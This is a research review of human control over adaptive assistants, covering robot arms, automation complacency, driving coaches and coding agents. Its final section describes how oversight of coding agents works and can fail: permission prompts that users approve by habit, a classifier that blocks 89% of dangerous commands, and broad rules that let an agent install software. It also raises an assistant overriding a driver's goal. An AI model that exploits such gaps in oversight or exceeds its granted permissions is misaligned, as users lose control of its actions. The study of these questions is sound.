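The proposal follows the comparator model and assumes that users expect the arm to go where they push. In the experiment, larger average angles occurred in grasps with agency scores below neutral, but Collier and colleagues plotted this relation without reporting a correlation. They suggest that the angle reflects the immediate feeling of agency rather than the considered judgement. This remains untested because they compared the angle only with questionnaire answers, which capture the judgement.

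The angle has a serious weakness when the assistant learns. It shrinks as SARI gets better at reproducing its user's own commands, even as the machine's share grows. It is also undefined once the user lets go of the joystick, since a_human is then zero. That could not happen in this study, because the arm moved only while the user was pushing.

### Help that people credit to themselves

In the 2015 experiment by Wen and colleagues, 17 students steered a moving dot into a square with the left and right arrow keys. The dot responded after 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In half the trials, the computer ignored key presses that would have turned the dot away from the target if it was already heading roughly the right way. The researchers did not tell the students about this help.

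The computer's help improved both performance and felt control at the longer delays, where people made more mistakes, but affected neither at a delay of 100 milliseconds. Participants felt more in control when the computer discarded many of their commands than when it carried out all of them. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021) reports that Inoue and colleagues found the same increase in felt control after telling participants about the help.

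Ueda and colleagues then varied the amount of help in two experiments with 30 people each. Participants used a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a bar that moved unpredictably. The computer shrank the distance between the cursor and the centre by a fixed percentage, again without telling anyone. This amounts to blending positions instead of velocities:

displayed position = β · target + (1 − β) · joystick position

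If the joystick position is 10 cm too far left, the cursor appears 3.4 cm too far left at β = 0.66 and 1 cm at β = 0.9.

People felt more in control at β = 0.33 than when steering alone, and not significantly more or less so at 0.66, 0.8, 0.85 or 0.9. They felt less in control only at 0.95 and 1, although they rated their performance highest at those two values. The cursor vanished if they stopped moving the joystick for more than a second, so everyone kept steering, even at β = 1, where the joystick had no effect.

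The participants' steering seems to have got worse while they still felt in control. In one participant's recordings, the joystick strayed further from the target as the help increased from 80% to 95%, but the displayed cursor hid these errors. Ueda and colleagues suggest that people could not compare their own steering with the result until the gap became obvious.

Assistance can also increase people's sense of control when they can physically feel it. In *The Role of Variability in Human–Machine Interaction Experience* (Kille, Hagemann and colleagues, 2026), 41 people moved the end of a robot arm between targets while software made it behave like a 50 kg load. They rated their agency at an average of 4.82 out of 7 without assistance, 5.35 with a controller that restricted natural variation in their movements, and 5.46 with one that allowed more of it. The average error at the target fell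 from 2.35 cm without assistance to 0.69 and 0.60 cm respectively. Participants found the less restrictive controller easier to use, but their agency ratings for the two controllers did not differ significantly. Kille and colleagues conclude that reaching the target mattered more for agency than the fine detail of the movement.

### Why the same share can feel so different

Operators felt a clear loss of control over the robot arm when the machine's share of the blend (β) was 0.75, but not over the cursor, even at 0.9. The machine's share therefore cannot fully explain when operators feel a loss of control. Neither can better performance, because the robot arm also took shorter paths with more help.

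| Study | How the help related to the operator's input | Did operators know about it? | Felt control compared with no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collier and colleagues, robot arm | The arm visibly left the direction of the push | Yes | Lower from β = 0.5 upward |
| Wen and colleagues, moving dot | The computer dropped wrong key presses, which a delay masked | No | Higher at long delays, otherwise unchanged |
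| Ueda and colleagues, cursor | The cursor moved with the joystick but with smaller errors | No | Higher at 0.33, lower from 0.95 |
| Kille and colleagues, heavy load | The robot pushed toward the target the person was aiming for | They could feel it, but the modes had neutral names | Higher |

The most plausible explanation is that help reduces felt control only slightly if people cannot easily detect a conflict with their own movement, and can increase it if they would otherwise struggle. People grasping a can with a responsive arm have a clear idea of where the arm should go next, so they easily notice any deviation. A delayed dot, an erratic target or a heavy load makes it harder to tell a correction from one's own success. Knowing about the help matters less, since Inoue's participants knew about it and still felt more in control. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review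 of human–machine interaction, also reports that people feel more in control when they perform better, even when they know that their performance is largely due to outside factors.

Two studies of driving fit this account. In an earlier simulator experiment that Wen and colleagues summarise, the software steered only when the car was leaving the road, yet drivers felt less in control than when driving manually. They presumably wanted to stay on the road too, but they could easily detect the intervention. *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance* (Wen, Yun and colleagues, 2021) studied help that did what the driver was about to do anyway. Nineteen men drove in a simulator where a car cut in front of them and suddenly slowed down. In half of the trials, the software braked after 100 milliseconds, while drivers take about 700. The researchers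 did not tell the drivers about the help. Drivers rated their performance higher with it, but their sense of control did not differ significantly. With 19 people, the study could have missed a modest drop.

Operators can therefore lose the sense of control even when the software shares their goal, if it reaches that goal in an unexpected way. The 2019 review describes an example with a remote-controlled construction machine. When the software nudged the operators' movements toward an ideal path, they felt almost as much in control as they did under manual operation. They felt much less in control when the software instead steered toward the goal, as the robot arm in Collier's study did.

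The timing of help also affects how much control people feel. *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* describes an artificial hand that tightens its grip when an object slips. This help reduced felt control, but less so when it came after a delay of 400 or 500 milliseconds, which matched the user's reaction time. Longer delays appeared to reduce felt control again. A few people did not notice the well-timed help and reported high agency. The braking software acted well before the driver could, yet caused no such loss, possibly because the simulator gave no sensation of slowing down, whereas users of the artificial hand could feel it move.

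### A more reliable assistant can weaken binding

An assistant that learns should become more reliable, and this may affect how much control operators feel, separately from how much of the work it does. Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, analysed data from 34 people who judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right and pressed a key to avoid it. On some trials they chose for themselves, and on others they had to follow the computer's choice. The computer's average accuracy was either lower than the participants', about the same or higher. In half the trials, it also displayed its confidence. A tone followed each key press, and participants estimated the interval between the two.

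With the confidence display, people underestimated the interval by 184 milliseconds when the computer was least reliable and by 121 when it was most reliable. A larger underestimate is usually interpreted as a stronger sense of agency, which would mean that people felt more agency with the least reliable version. Without the display, reliability made no significant difference. Vantrepotte and colleagues suggest that people are more attentive when they can see that an assistant is unreliable. However, people were most satisfied with the most reliable version.

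If this carries over to learning assistants, people could grow more satisfied with an improving assistant while their implicit sense of agency declines. But binding may not have measured agency here. When the computer did not display its confidence, binding was stronger on trials where the computer imposed the answer than on trials where people chose freely, the reverse of what Berberian and colleagues found with the autopilot. Vantrepotte and colleagues treat binding partly as a sign of how much effort people think a task demands, and they deliberately collected no agency ratings to compare it with.

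### Three levels of autonomy in a brain-controlled robot

*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026) compared three fixed levels of autonomy with 30 healthy people. They worked in pairs, each controlling a mobile robot in a simulated kitchen, and had ten minutes to serve themselves the right food and drink. At the lowest level, they looked at zones on a screen to drive the robot, looked at objects to select them, and chose actions by imagining movements, which were detected by scalp electrodes. At the middle level, they only had to look at a destination and the robot drove itself there. At the highest level, they chose a meal and a drink by imagined movement, and the robot did the rest.

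| Level | Pairs that succeeded | Average time spent giving commands |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted teleoperation | 2 of 15 | 250 seconds |
| Shared autonomy | 12 of 15 | 143 seconds |
| Full automation | 10 of 15 | 17 seconds |

The time people spent giving commands fell by 93% from the lowest autonomy level to the highest, but their sense of agency hardly changed. Autonomy level had a barely significant overall effect on positive feelings of agency (p = 0.046), and no two levels differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The largest difference was between shared autonomy and full automation, with stronger feelings of agency under shared autonomy (p = 0.065). Feelings of helplessness did not differ significantly either. Most participants preferred full automation because it took less effort, though some wanted to be able to intervene.

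This does not show that full automation preserves agency. The software identified imagined movements correctly only 59% of the time, against 50% for guessing, so even the lowest level of automation offered unreliable control. Full automation depended on this signal for every choice, while the other levels also used the much more dependable eye tracker. Douglas and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to this combination of devices.

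### A share that grows in small steps

None of these experiments let an assistant increase its share by learning from use. Except in the dial trials, the researchers set the level of help for each trial or block, usually in shuffled order. An operator whose level of help goes from 0.75 to 0 to 0.5 can compare the levels in a way that a learning assistant would not allow.

The results do suggest how an operator might miss a gradual shift. If an assistant raised β by 0.05 after each use, β would go from 0 to 0.8 in 16 uses, and each step would be half the difference of 0.1 that most of Collier's participants failed to notice. Those participants were comparing two consecutive grasps and trying to detect a difference. Someone who uses the arm to open the fridge once a day has to remember how much it helped yesterday and has no particular reason to check, so they might miss even larger steps.

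An operator who notices none of the increases in help might still feel little control at the end, since Collier's participants reported low control at high levels of help without having to notice a gradual rise. But a learning assistant could also help without much reducing the operator's feeling of control. If it copies the operator's usual path, the operator has little conflict to detect, and if it makes the task go better, the operator may take credit for the improvement. Operators may also come to expect the assisted movement. Ueda and colleagues point out that people adjust their predictions to the tools they use, and that nobody knows whether using an automated tool overwrites what they had learned before.

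Researchers could test whether operators feel the loss of control by bringing two groups to the same β, one in small steps and one in a single jump, and asking both after every use how much control they feel. A third group could have a dial. The dial in Collier's study returned to 0.5 before each attempt, and many people left it there or nearby. If a learning assistant raised that starting point a little each day, people might leave the dial at each new setting too.

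## Over-reliance and skill when the assistant hands tasks back

Whether or not operators feel they have lost control, they may have to take it back if the assistant fails or meets a situation that is new to it. They then need to notice the problem, understand what is happening and have the skill to act. Flight-simulation experiments from the 1990s show how people stop noticing failures and how briefly returning a task to them can help. Driving experiments from 2025 and 2026 test whether assistance can build a person's skill instead of replacing it.

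### People miss more failures when automation is consistent

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 adults do three tasks at once on one screen. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred, switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, and pressed a key whenever a pointer on one of four gauges moved away from its normal position.

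A computer did most of the work on the gauges. When it detected a fault, it turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice and respond. The researchers told participants to focus on the other two tasks, but warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any faults it missed.

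Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For some participants, the computer caught the same number in every block, either 14 (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between the two. The experiment lasted twelve blocks, and the researchers switched the automation off for the last two to simulate a complete failure.

People with alternating automation and people with consistent automation did not differ significantly in the first block, but in every later block the alternating group caught significantly more of the faults the computer missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the consistent group's rate stayed low. When the automation shut down and the consistent group could no longer rely on it, they improved but still did not catch up.

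Researchers call it complacency when people check an automated system too little because they assume without good reason that all is well. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form a fixed view of a machine when they first encounter it, and that each similar encounter reinforces this view. Automation that keeps changing would prevent the view from becoming fixed.

People with consistent automation did not do measurably better at tracking or fuel management, which weakens the argument that they missed faults because they sensibly gave those tasks more attention. Participants whose computer detected 9 of 16 faults and those whose computer detected 14 also did not differ significantly in the share they caught of the faults their computer missed. This second result is less certain because the 24 participants were spread over four subgroups, so a real difference could have gone undetected.

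Complacency seems to depend on having other things to do. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people, using the same kind of simulation. When watching the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation was consistent. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such studies, also finds that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Someone who chats with a visitor while a robot arm fetches a drink divides their attention in a similar way.

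### Why the problem stays hidden until the automation fails

Let r be the fraction of faults that the automation catches, and d the fraction of the remaining faults that the operator catches. Together they catch

r + (1 − r) · d

The table compares an attentive operator (d = 80%) with an inattentive one (d = 40%). These two values are illustrations, not results.

| Faults the automation catches | Joint detection, attentive operator | Joint detection, inattentive operator |
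|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| 87.5% | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| 56.25% | 91.3% | 73.8% |
| None (shutdown) | 80% | 40% |

When automation is very good, an inattentive operator barely changes the joint result, so nobody would see a problem from that result. After the automation shuts down, the inattentive operator catches half as many faults as the attentive one. In the 1992 experiment, too, alternating automation had its largest advantage in joint detection after the shutdown. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares automation to a tree that falls harder the taller it has grown.

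A learning assistant would probably make many mistakes in its first week and few after several months. Neither group in the 1992 experiment encountered this pattern. If Parasuraman and colleagues are right about why complacency develops, the early mistakes might keep people alert for a while. Complacency could set in once the assistant became steady and its remaining errors were rare and probably confined to unfamiliar situations. This is speculation, because the automation in these experiments followed a script and did not improve.

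### Returning the task for ten minutes

Giving the task back to the operator from time to time is a more practical way to keep them attentive than making the assistant unreliable. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this over three 30-minute sessions with the same combination of tracking, fuel management and automated monitoring.

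In one group, everyone took over the monitoring task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only people who had detected too few failures to meet a set criterion did so. In the control groups, the task stayed automated throughout. All groups were poor at detecting automation failures during the first 40 minutes. Once the automation resumed, both groups that had received the task back detected significantly more failures.

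Handing tasks back on a fixed schedule is simple but interrupts people who are monitoring well. A performance criterion avoids those interruptions, but the system can apply it only with data on which failures the person missed. This data was available in the simulation because the researchers had planted the faults. In real use, an assistant that fails to detect a fault usually cannot detect that its operator missed it too.

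The ten minutes may have helped both by giving people practice at spotting faults and by reminding them how common faults were, since they had to deal with every fault themselves. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer simulation, built from simple connected units, that reproduces complacency, the effect of varying reliability and the benefit of returning control. The simulation includes no judgement about whether the automation deserves trust, so complacency need not involve a deliberate decision to stop checking.

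The experiment ended after about 40 more minutes of automation, so it does not show how long the benefit lasts. If the benefit fades within an hour or two, the operator will need to take the task back repeatedly.

People might also perform worse just after they resume a task that the assistant hands back. Another experiment in the 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues, also with 24 people, tested for this. Three groups of six each had one of the tasks automated for ten minutes between two ten-minute periods of manual control, and repeated this cycle four times. A fourth group had no automation. Automating one task generally helped people with the others, though the benefit shrank with practice. When people took the automated task back, they did not do significantly worse than before.

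Meanwhile, participants watched the automated task only loosely. The researchers had built small irregularities into it, such as a target that slowly drifted, and asked participants to report any they saw. Participants reported 50% of the irregularities in tracking, 40% in monitoring and 25% in fuel management. They may have noticed more than they reported, since the researchers deliberately did not ask after every block. Ten minutes of automation was evidently too short to damage their skill, but they already seemed to miss much of what the automation did.

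### These systems followed rules and did not learn

These experiments are often relevant to learning assistants, but none tested one. The 1992 systems switched according to a schedule. The 1996 performance rule used each person's results, but it applied the same criterion to everyone and did not change with experience.

*The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) describes US Navy research on this kind of switching in cockpits. The system may take over all or part of a task, or change what the task demands of the pilot, for instance by replacing manual control with voice commands.

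One of the program's tentative guidelines is to automate the harder or less rewarding tasks, because pilots are inclined to do the others anyway. The Navy researchers wanted to manage workload, and the guideline makes sense for relieving an overloaded pilot. Over a longer period, it would also take away pilots' practice at the tasks that are hardest to resume, which could weaken their skills.

*Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), an evidence review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, found that adaptive automation generally improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. The automation also helped operators recognise and recover from failures, but research on this was limited.

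### The out-of-the-loop problem

An operator who notices a failure may still not be ready to deal with it. Operators who steer a process keep track of its state because they continually see how it responds. If they only watch, they can lose track and then have to work out what is happening before acting. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. It involves a loss of situation awareness, meaning knowledge of what is going on and what is likely to happen next.

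Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that designers may leave operators with an arbitrary set of tasks that nobody has thought to support. Operators typically have to monitor the automatic system and take over if it fails. They then need manual skill to stabilise the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault. An operator who only monitors gets little practice at manual control and, if failures are rare, little at diagnosis.

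In Scimex's *Vehicle automation can leave drivers “out of the loop” and at risk*, Ben Morrison, who studies how pilots' skills decline, explains that pilots sometimes have several minutes to detect a problem, diagnose it and take manual control. A driver may have only seconds, so an approach that gives a pilot time to regain awareness of the situation may fail in a car.

A designer can keep people in the loop by automating less of the task, returning it to them more often, or both. Kaber and Endsley compared these options in 2004, using a simulated control task that people performed while also monitoring a gauge. They varied how much of the main task the computer did and for how much of the time. The amount of automation mainly determined how well people performed the main task and how aware they were of its state. Performance was best at low levels of automation, while awareness was highest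 at intermediate levels. The proportion of time under automation mainly affected how heavy the workload felt and how well people monitored the gauge, which they did better when the computer ran the main task for longer.

*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* cites this study as one of several that support adaptive automation, but the result is more mixed, because returning the task more often leaves operators less attention for other things. In this study, too, the researchers set the levels and the switching times, and the computer did not learn. The same chapter also warns that too little work can be as dangerous as too much because attention slips, a danger that a system designed only to relieve busy operators would miss.

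Power grid operators face a slower version of the same problem. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) warn that persuasive recommendations could lead operators to rely too heavily on an assistant and gradually lose their expertise. The results could be catastrophic when the assistant fails. Operators can take months to learn a different part of the grid, so lost expertise would be slow to rebuild. Marot and colleagues therefore define an assistant partly by whether it helps operators develop their skills, and they recommend regular training and manual problem-solving. They propose a design but do not test whether it would preserve those skills.

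### Using assistance to find out what a driver can learn

Handing the whole task back at set times is a crude way to maintain skill, because people may spend the time on parts they have already mastered or parts still too hard for them. Educational psychologists use Lev Vygotsky's term "zone of proximal development" for what a learner can do with help but not yet alone. Two driving studies use shared control to locate this zone.

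In the earlier study, Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, present Z-COACH, a system that compares how someone drives with and without assistance. Participants drove a simulated two-mile race track, first alone and then with the machine supplying 80% of the steering, throttle and brake commands. For each skill, the software adds up the improvement due to assistance on every segment of the track, giving more weight to segments where the skill matters:

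learnability of a skill = sum over segments of (relevance of the skill) × (score with help − score alone)

The driver then practises the skill with the highest total. If that skill is braking, the driver gets full control of the brake, and the machine keeps 80% of the steering and throttle.

The researchers first tested the software's choice of skill with 20 participants, half with strong assistance and half with very weak assistance (a machine share of 5%). A professional racing coach watched videos of their driving and ranked the skills each should work on. With strong assistance, the software's choice matched the coach's judgment more than 90% of the time. It matched less often when the software did not use information about how people drove with assistance. The test was fairly easy, though, because the coach ranked braking first for only two participants, so the choice was mostly between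 steering and throttle.

Another 30 people then spent five minutes practising, either alone or with Z-COACH. The table shows how their unassisted driving changed between the first laps and the last.

| Measure | Practice alone | Practice with Z-COACH |
|---|---|---|
| Laps completed within three minutes | +7 percentage points | +28 percentage points |
| Lap time | −11 seconds | −29 seconds |
| Times the car crossed lane lines or left the track | −3.4 | −33.5 |
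| Jerk (lower means smoother driving) | +2.1 | −6.6 |

The differences in lap time, lane crossings and jerk were statistically significant. Participants found the coaching more challenging than the ordinary assistance but no more helpful. One participant who practised steering felt no better during the coaching, but said of the laps afterwards, "I swear I had improved my steering". An assistant that learned only from users' ratings might therefore drop the kind of help that teaches them most.

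### Proximal State Nudging

Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, apply the same idea to situations instead of skills. A situation, or state, includes the car's position, direction and speed. The software estimates how well the driver would do from that state with assistance and without it:

φ(s) = expected score from s with assistance − expected score from s alone

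It then rescales φ, the estimated learnability, to lie between 0 and 1. The value is low for a straight stretch that the driver has mastered, because help adds little, and for a skid that the driver can't recover from even with help.

To choose a path, the software compares several possible ones and gives each a score J:

J = w₁ · (average φ along the path) + w₂ · (task reward)

Suppose a clean racing line has an average learnability of 0.3 and a reward of 0.9, while a wider line has 0.8 and 0.6. With both weights at 0.5, as in the study, the clean line scores 0.6 and the wider one 0.7. The assistant therefore guides the driver onto the wider line, where there is more to learn. If w₁, the weight on learnability, were 0, the assistant would choose the clean line.

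The general version of the method also lowers the machine's share of control where learnability is high, on the reasoning that drivers can learn from a result only if they can tell that their own actions caused it. In this report's notation, the share becomes β · (1 − φ). If β is 0.8, the machine's share is 0.72 where φ is 0.1 and 0.08 where φ is 0.9.

Proximal State Nudging helps less where φ is highest, which is where help improves the result most. An assistant designed only for performance would use the same estimate to help more there.

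But φ measures how much the machine improves the result, which is not necessarily how much the person learns. If the machine supplies 80% of the commands, it may park the car well from a position that baffles a novice, and φ would be large even if the novice learned nothing. Instead of modelling how people learn, Srivastava and colleagues assume that a larger φ means more learning, so the method needs testing on real learners.

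### What 60 drivers learned

Srivastava and colleagues first tested the method on simulated learners, computer programs that practised landing a spacecraft. The assistant updated its estimate of learnability every 30 attempts. After 300 attempts, learners trained with this method landed better on their own than those trained with three other kinds of assistance or with none.

They then recruited 60 people, mostly university students, 30 for a racing task and 30 for parallel parking. In each task, ten people practised with Proximal State Nudging, ten with ordinary blended assistance at a machine share of 0.8, and ten alone. Everyone drove without assistance before and after practice, so the final trials measured their unaided performance. Racers practised for two laps of at most three minutes each, and parkers for four attempts.

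In the racing task, lap times improved about five times as much with Proximal State Nudging as with blended assistance. People who practised alone improved their lap times significantly more than either group, but their driving was less smooth and less like an expert's than that of people trained with nudging. During practice, drivers with Proximal State Nudging also had about 50% fewer collisions than those driving alone.

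The largest gain came when participants parked from a starting angle they had not practised, where unassisted performance improved more than seven times as much with nudging as with blended assistance. The statistical evidence for this advantage was less clear from the familiar angle. Nudging again led to significantly fewer collisions during practice than practising alone, but blended assistance was safer still, so nudging reduced the conflict between safety and learning without removing it.

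"Seven times" is less precise than it sounds. If two groups improve by 1 and 7 seconds, the ratio is seven, but if they improve by 10 and 16 seconds, the same 6-second difference gives a ratio of 1.6. The reported ratio is large partly because people learned so little with blended assistance. That small gain is informative because blending is the standard way to share control, but each figure is based on only ten people per group.

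The comparison also leaves some doubt about why nudging worked. In the racing task, blended assistance followed one expert demonstration, while the nudging assistant chose among five, so people may have learned more only because they experienced more varied driving. Another group whose assistant picked among the five at random would show whether the estimate of learnability made the difference.

The paper presents the method as a way to reduce skill atrophy, the gradual loss of ability under assistance. Its participants were learning a new task or practising a difficult one, and had not spent months driving with assistance. The study therefore shows that a different kind of assistance can help people gain skill, but not that it stops experienced drivers from losing it. The experiment took about an hour and the final test came right after practice, so it also doesn't show how much people would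 remember a week later. Srivastava and colleagues call for longer studies of retention.

### Handing back control has to be part of the goal

Proximal State Nudging returns control because its score includes a term for the user's learning, and the designer decides how much that term counts. Some rehabilitation robots reduce their assistance over time because engineers added a term to the learning rule that makes it decay. SARI, the robot arm that learned to open a drawer, is trained only to predict the user's commands, so nothing in its training goal would lead it to hand back an easy task to keep the user in practice. Adaptation can move control in either direction, but without a term that favors returning control, there is little reason to expect it to move back toward the operator.

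Some operators would not want the assistant to build their skill. A learner on a race track is there to improve, but someone parking outside a hospital may just want to park. An assistant that guided that driver into a more instructive approach without telling them would override their goal for the sake of their future skill. Operators could instead choose when to practise. An exoskeleton user, for example, might want exercise in the morning and reliable help at lunch.

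Both driving methods also need an expert to imitate and a way to score success. Srivastava and colleagues used recorded laps by expert drivers for the racing task and a planning algorithm for parking. They note that other forms of shared control have the same requirements, but these are harder to meet in a kitchen, where only the user knows which cup they want and there may be no expert way to reach it. Marot's grid operators would also need a reliable expert policy for rare emergencies, when their own skill matters most.

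In the human study, the assistant did not learn during use. The researchers expected people to learn slowly, so they estimated learnability beforehand from other novices and kept the estimates fixed for the hour. They used 50 recorded drives for racing and 272 attempts by 17 people for parking. Z-COACH, the earlier system, used each participant's own laps, but only once, to select a skill.

A fixed estimate may be good enough for an hour but would go out of date over months. The assistant would still guide a driver toward the tight turn near the end of the track after the driver had mastered it. To update the estimate, the assistant would have to compare the driver's current performance with and without help, as it did with the simulated learners. It would therefore need regular stretches of unassisted driving, which would also serve as withdrawal tests of what the driver could still do alone.

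## Software agents that gain permissions and memory with use

In the driving studies, the machine supplied part of every steering command. A software agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take separate actions, such as editing a file or sending an email. Its share of control depends largely on which actions it may take without asking, and the list of those actions can grow for months without anyone retraining the model.

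### Memory and permission

A language model responds to the text it receives, known as its context. An agent can therefore adapt to one user if its software saves text from earlier sessions and adds it to the context in later ones. This makes the agent a learning assistant, even though the model's parameters stay the same.

At the start of each session, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, loads the user's standing instructions, such as "run the tests before saving a change." It also loads notes it has written itself, based on the user's corrections and preferences. According to Anthropic's documentation, the instructions and notes guide the agent but don't guarantee that it will follow them.

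Stored preferences can also mislead an assistant. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives the example of a request for a cat's present, where unrelated stored preferences pushed the answer toward party ideas. The robot arm that kept pulling toward the fridge when its user wanted a cup had a similar problem.

Permissions work separately from memory. In manual mode, Claude Code needs the user's approval before it edits a file or runs most shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. The user can often choose "don't ask again". According to Anthropic, this choice is permanent for a shell command within the same project, but lasts only until the end of the session for file edits. The approval for edits works a little like forgetting in the therapy robots, because the agent's authority shrinks again unless the user renews it.

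An agent's permissions determine what it can do without asking, and they need not grow with its memory, which affects what it tries to do. A user can give a new agent almost full authority in the first minute, or still require an agent with months of notes to ask before every edit.

### One coding task, months apart

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix an online shop that shows the wrong delivery date and publish the fix. At first, the developer uses manual mode. Over the following months, they correct the agent, save rules and turn on automatic approval for edits. The table shows how decisions might shift from the developer to the agent.

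| Decision | First use | After some months | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which problem to solve | User | User | Nothing |
| How to solve it | User picks one of the agent's proposals | Agent, following notes on earlier choices | Memory |
| Which files to change | User approves each edit | Agent | Permission |
| Which tests to run | User names the command and approves it | Agent | Memory and permission |
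| Whether to install extra software | User | Agent | An overly broad permission |
| Whether the fix is good enough | User reads every changed line | User reads the agent's summary | The user's habits |
| Whether to publish | User | User, unless a saved rule covers it | Possibly permission |

A user may let an agent install software without meaning to. A rule that lets the agent run any Python program may have been written to save time on tests, but it also covers programs that install software or delete files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. It puts the share with rules as broad as the Python one at 43%, and the share allowing any command at 5%.

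In real sessions, users also mostly decide what to do and leave the agent to decide how. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a language model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 sessions. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions but 20% of the execution decisions. The agent took about 12 actions per request for users the model rated as experts in the task and about five for those it rated as novices. An agent can therefore work unsupervised for a long stretch because the request is well specified, as well as because the user trusts it.

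### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most detailed data on how oversight changes as users gain experience. Among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

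Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions among experienced users as a change of strategy, from checking each step in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs attention. The rise suggests that many experienced users are still watching. However, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in only 32% of interruptions. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

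More frequent interruptions may not make up for the refusals that automatic approval removes. In Anthropic's later data, users refused 3% of permission prompts. If a turn contains five prompts, the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. A rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns would replace less than a third of those refusals. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different periods and the interruption rates include sessions with and without automatic approval.

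Whether the user has less control or a different kind depends on what the agent is doing. A permission prompt stops the agent before it acts, while an interruption usually comes after it has started. This difference matters little for a file edit that the user can reverse, but it matters a lot for a sent email or a deleted database. Users also seem to exercise more control over plans than over single steps. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval.

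Approving each action may give the user less control than it appears to, since someone who approves nearly everything exercises little control. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and the researchers replaced the command in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which resembles complacency. Testers may have been less careful because their own work was not at stake, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that prompts are unnecessary.

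In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default. In this mode, a separate model, the classifier, checks actions and blocks risky ones. The software returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In an experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Auto mode moves the decision about a single action from the user to the classifier, not to the agent itself.

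Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, according to Anthropic's documentation. Six months earlier, Anthropic had described agent-initiated stops as an important kind of oversight, and found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The new default makes usage data harder to interpret, because a session without permission prompts no longer means the user chose to turn them off.

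### A fully automatic assistant and a guided one

In *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me*, Khurana, Su and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 20 people to test how it feels to hand over a whole task. Participants worked on spreadsheets in Google Sheets and web page designs in Figma. One assistant tried to do the entire task from a written request. The other first let users correct its interpretation, then automated only simple steps and gave illustrated instructions for the rest.

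Most participants felt more in control with the guided assistant than with the automatic one (18 of 20 in the spreadsheet tasks and 16 of 20 in the design tasks). Participants also completed more of the work with the guided assistant, averaging 88.5% of the spreadsheet steps compared with 35% with the automatic one.

The automatic assistant's errors took more effort to fix than the guided assistant's. In one case, the automatic assistant coloured a whole spreadsheet instead of only the values above 40. Participants made 192 trial-and-error attempts with the automatic assistant and 89 with the guided one. About 75% of the attempts with the automatic assistant involved undoing its mistakes, compared with 15% for the guided assistant. Six people gave up on the automatic assistant entirely.

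Participants may have felt less in control because the automatic assistant was unreliable, so these results don't show that automation alone reduces felt control. Khurana and colleagues let the assistant fail on complex requests to mimic products of the time, and a current agent would probably make fewer such mistakes. Six participants, mostly men with a computer science background, preferred full automation anyway. The study compared two fixed designs, neither of which learned from its user. But 11 participants doubted that they could later do similar tasks without the automatic assistant, which would matter if an agent took over more of a task each month.

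### Growing trust, better models or learning about the user

A user may supervise an agent less because they have come to trust it, because its developer has released a better model, or because the agent has learned how they work. Usage data mostly doesn't separate these causes.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest Claude Code turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic notes that the growth was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, so better models are unlikely to be the only cause. It suggests growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements as explanations. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December while success on the hardest tasks doubled, which a better model could explain at least as well as growing trust. The comparison of new and experienced users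 has another weakness, since people who dislike the agent probably leave long before their 750th session. None of these figures separates users by how much the agent had stored about them.

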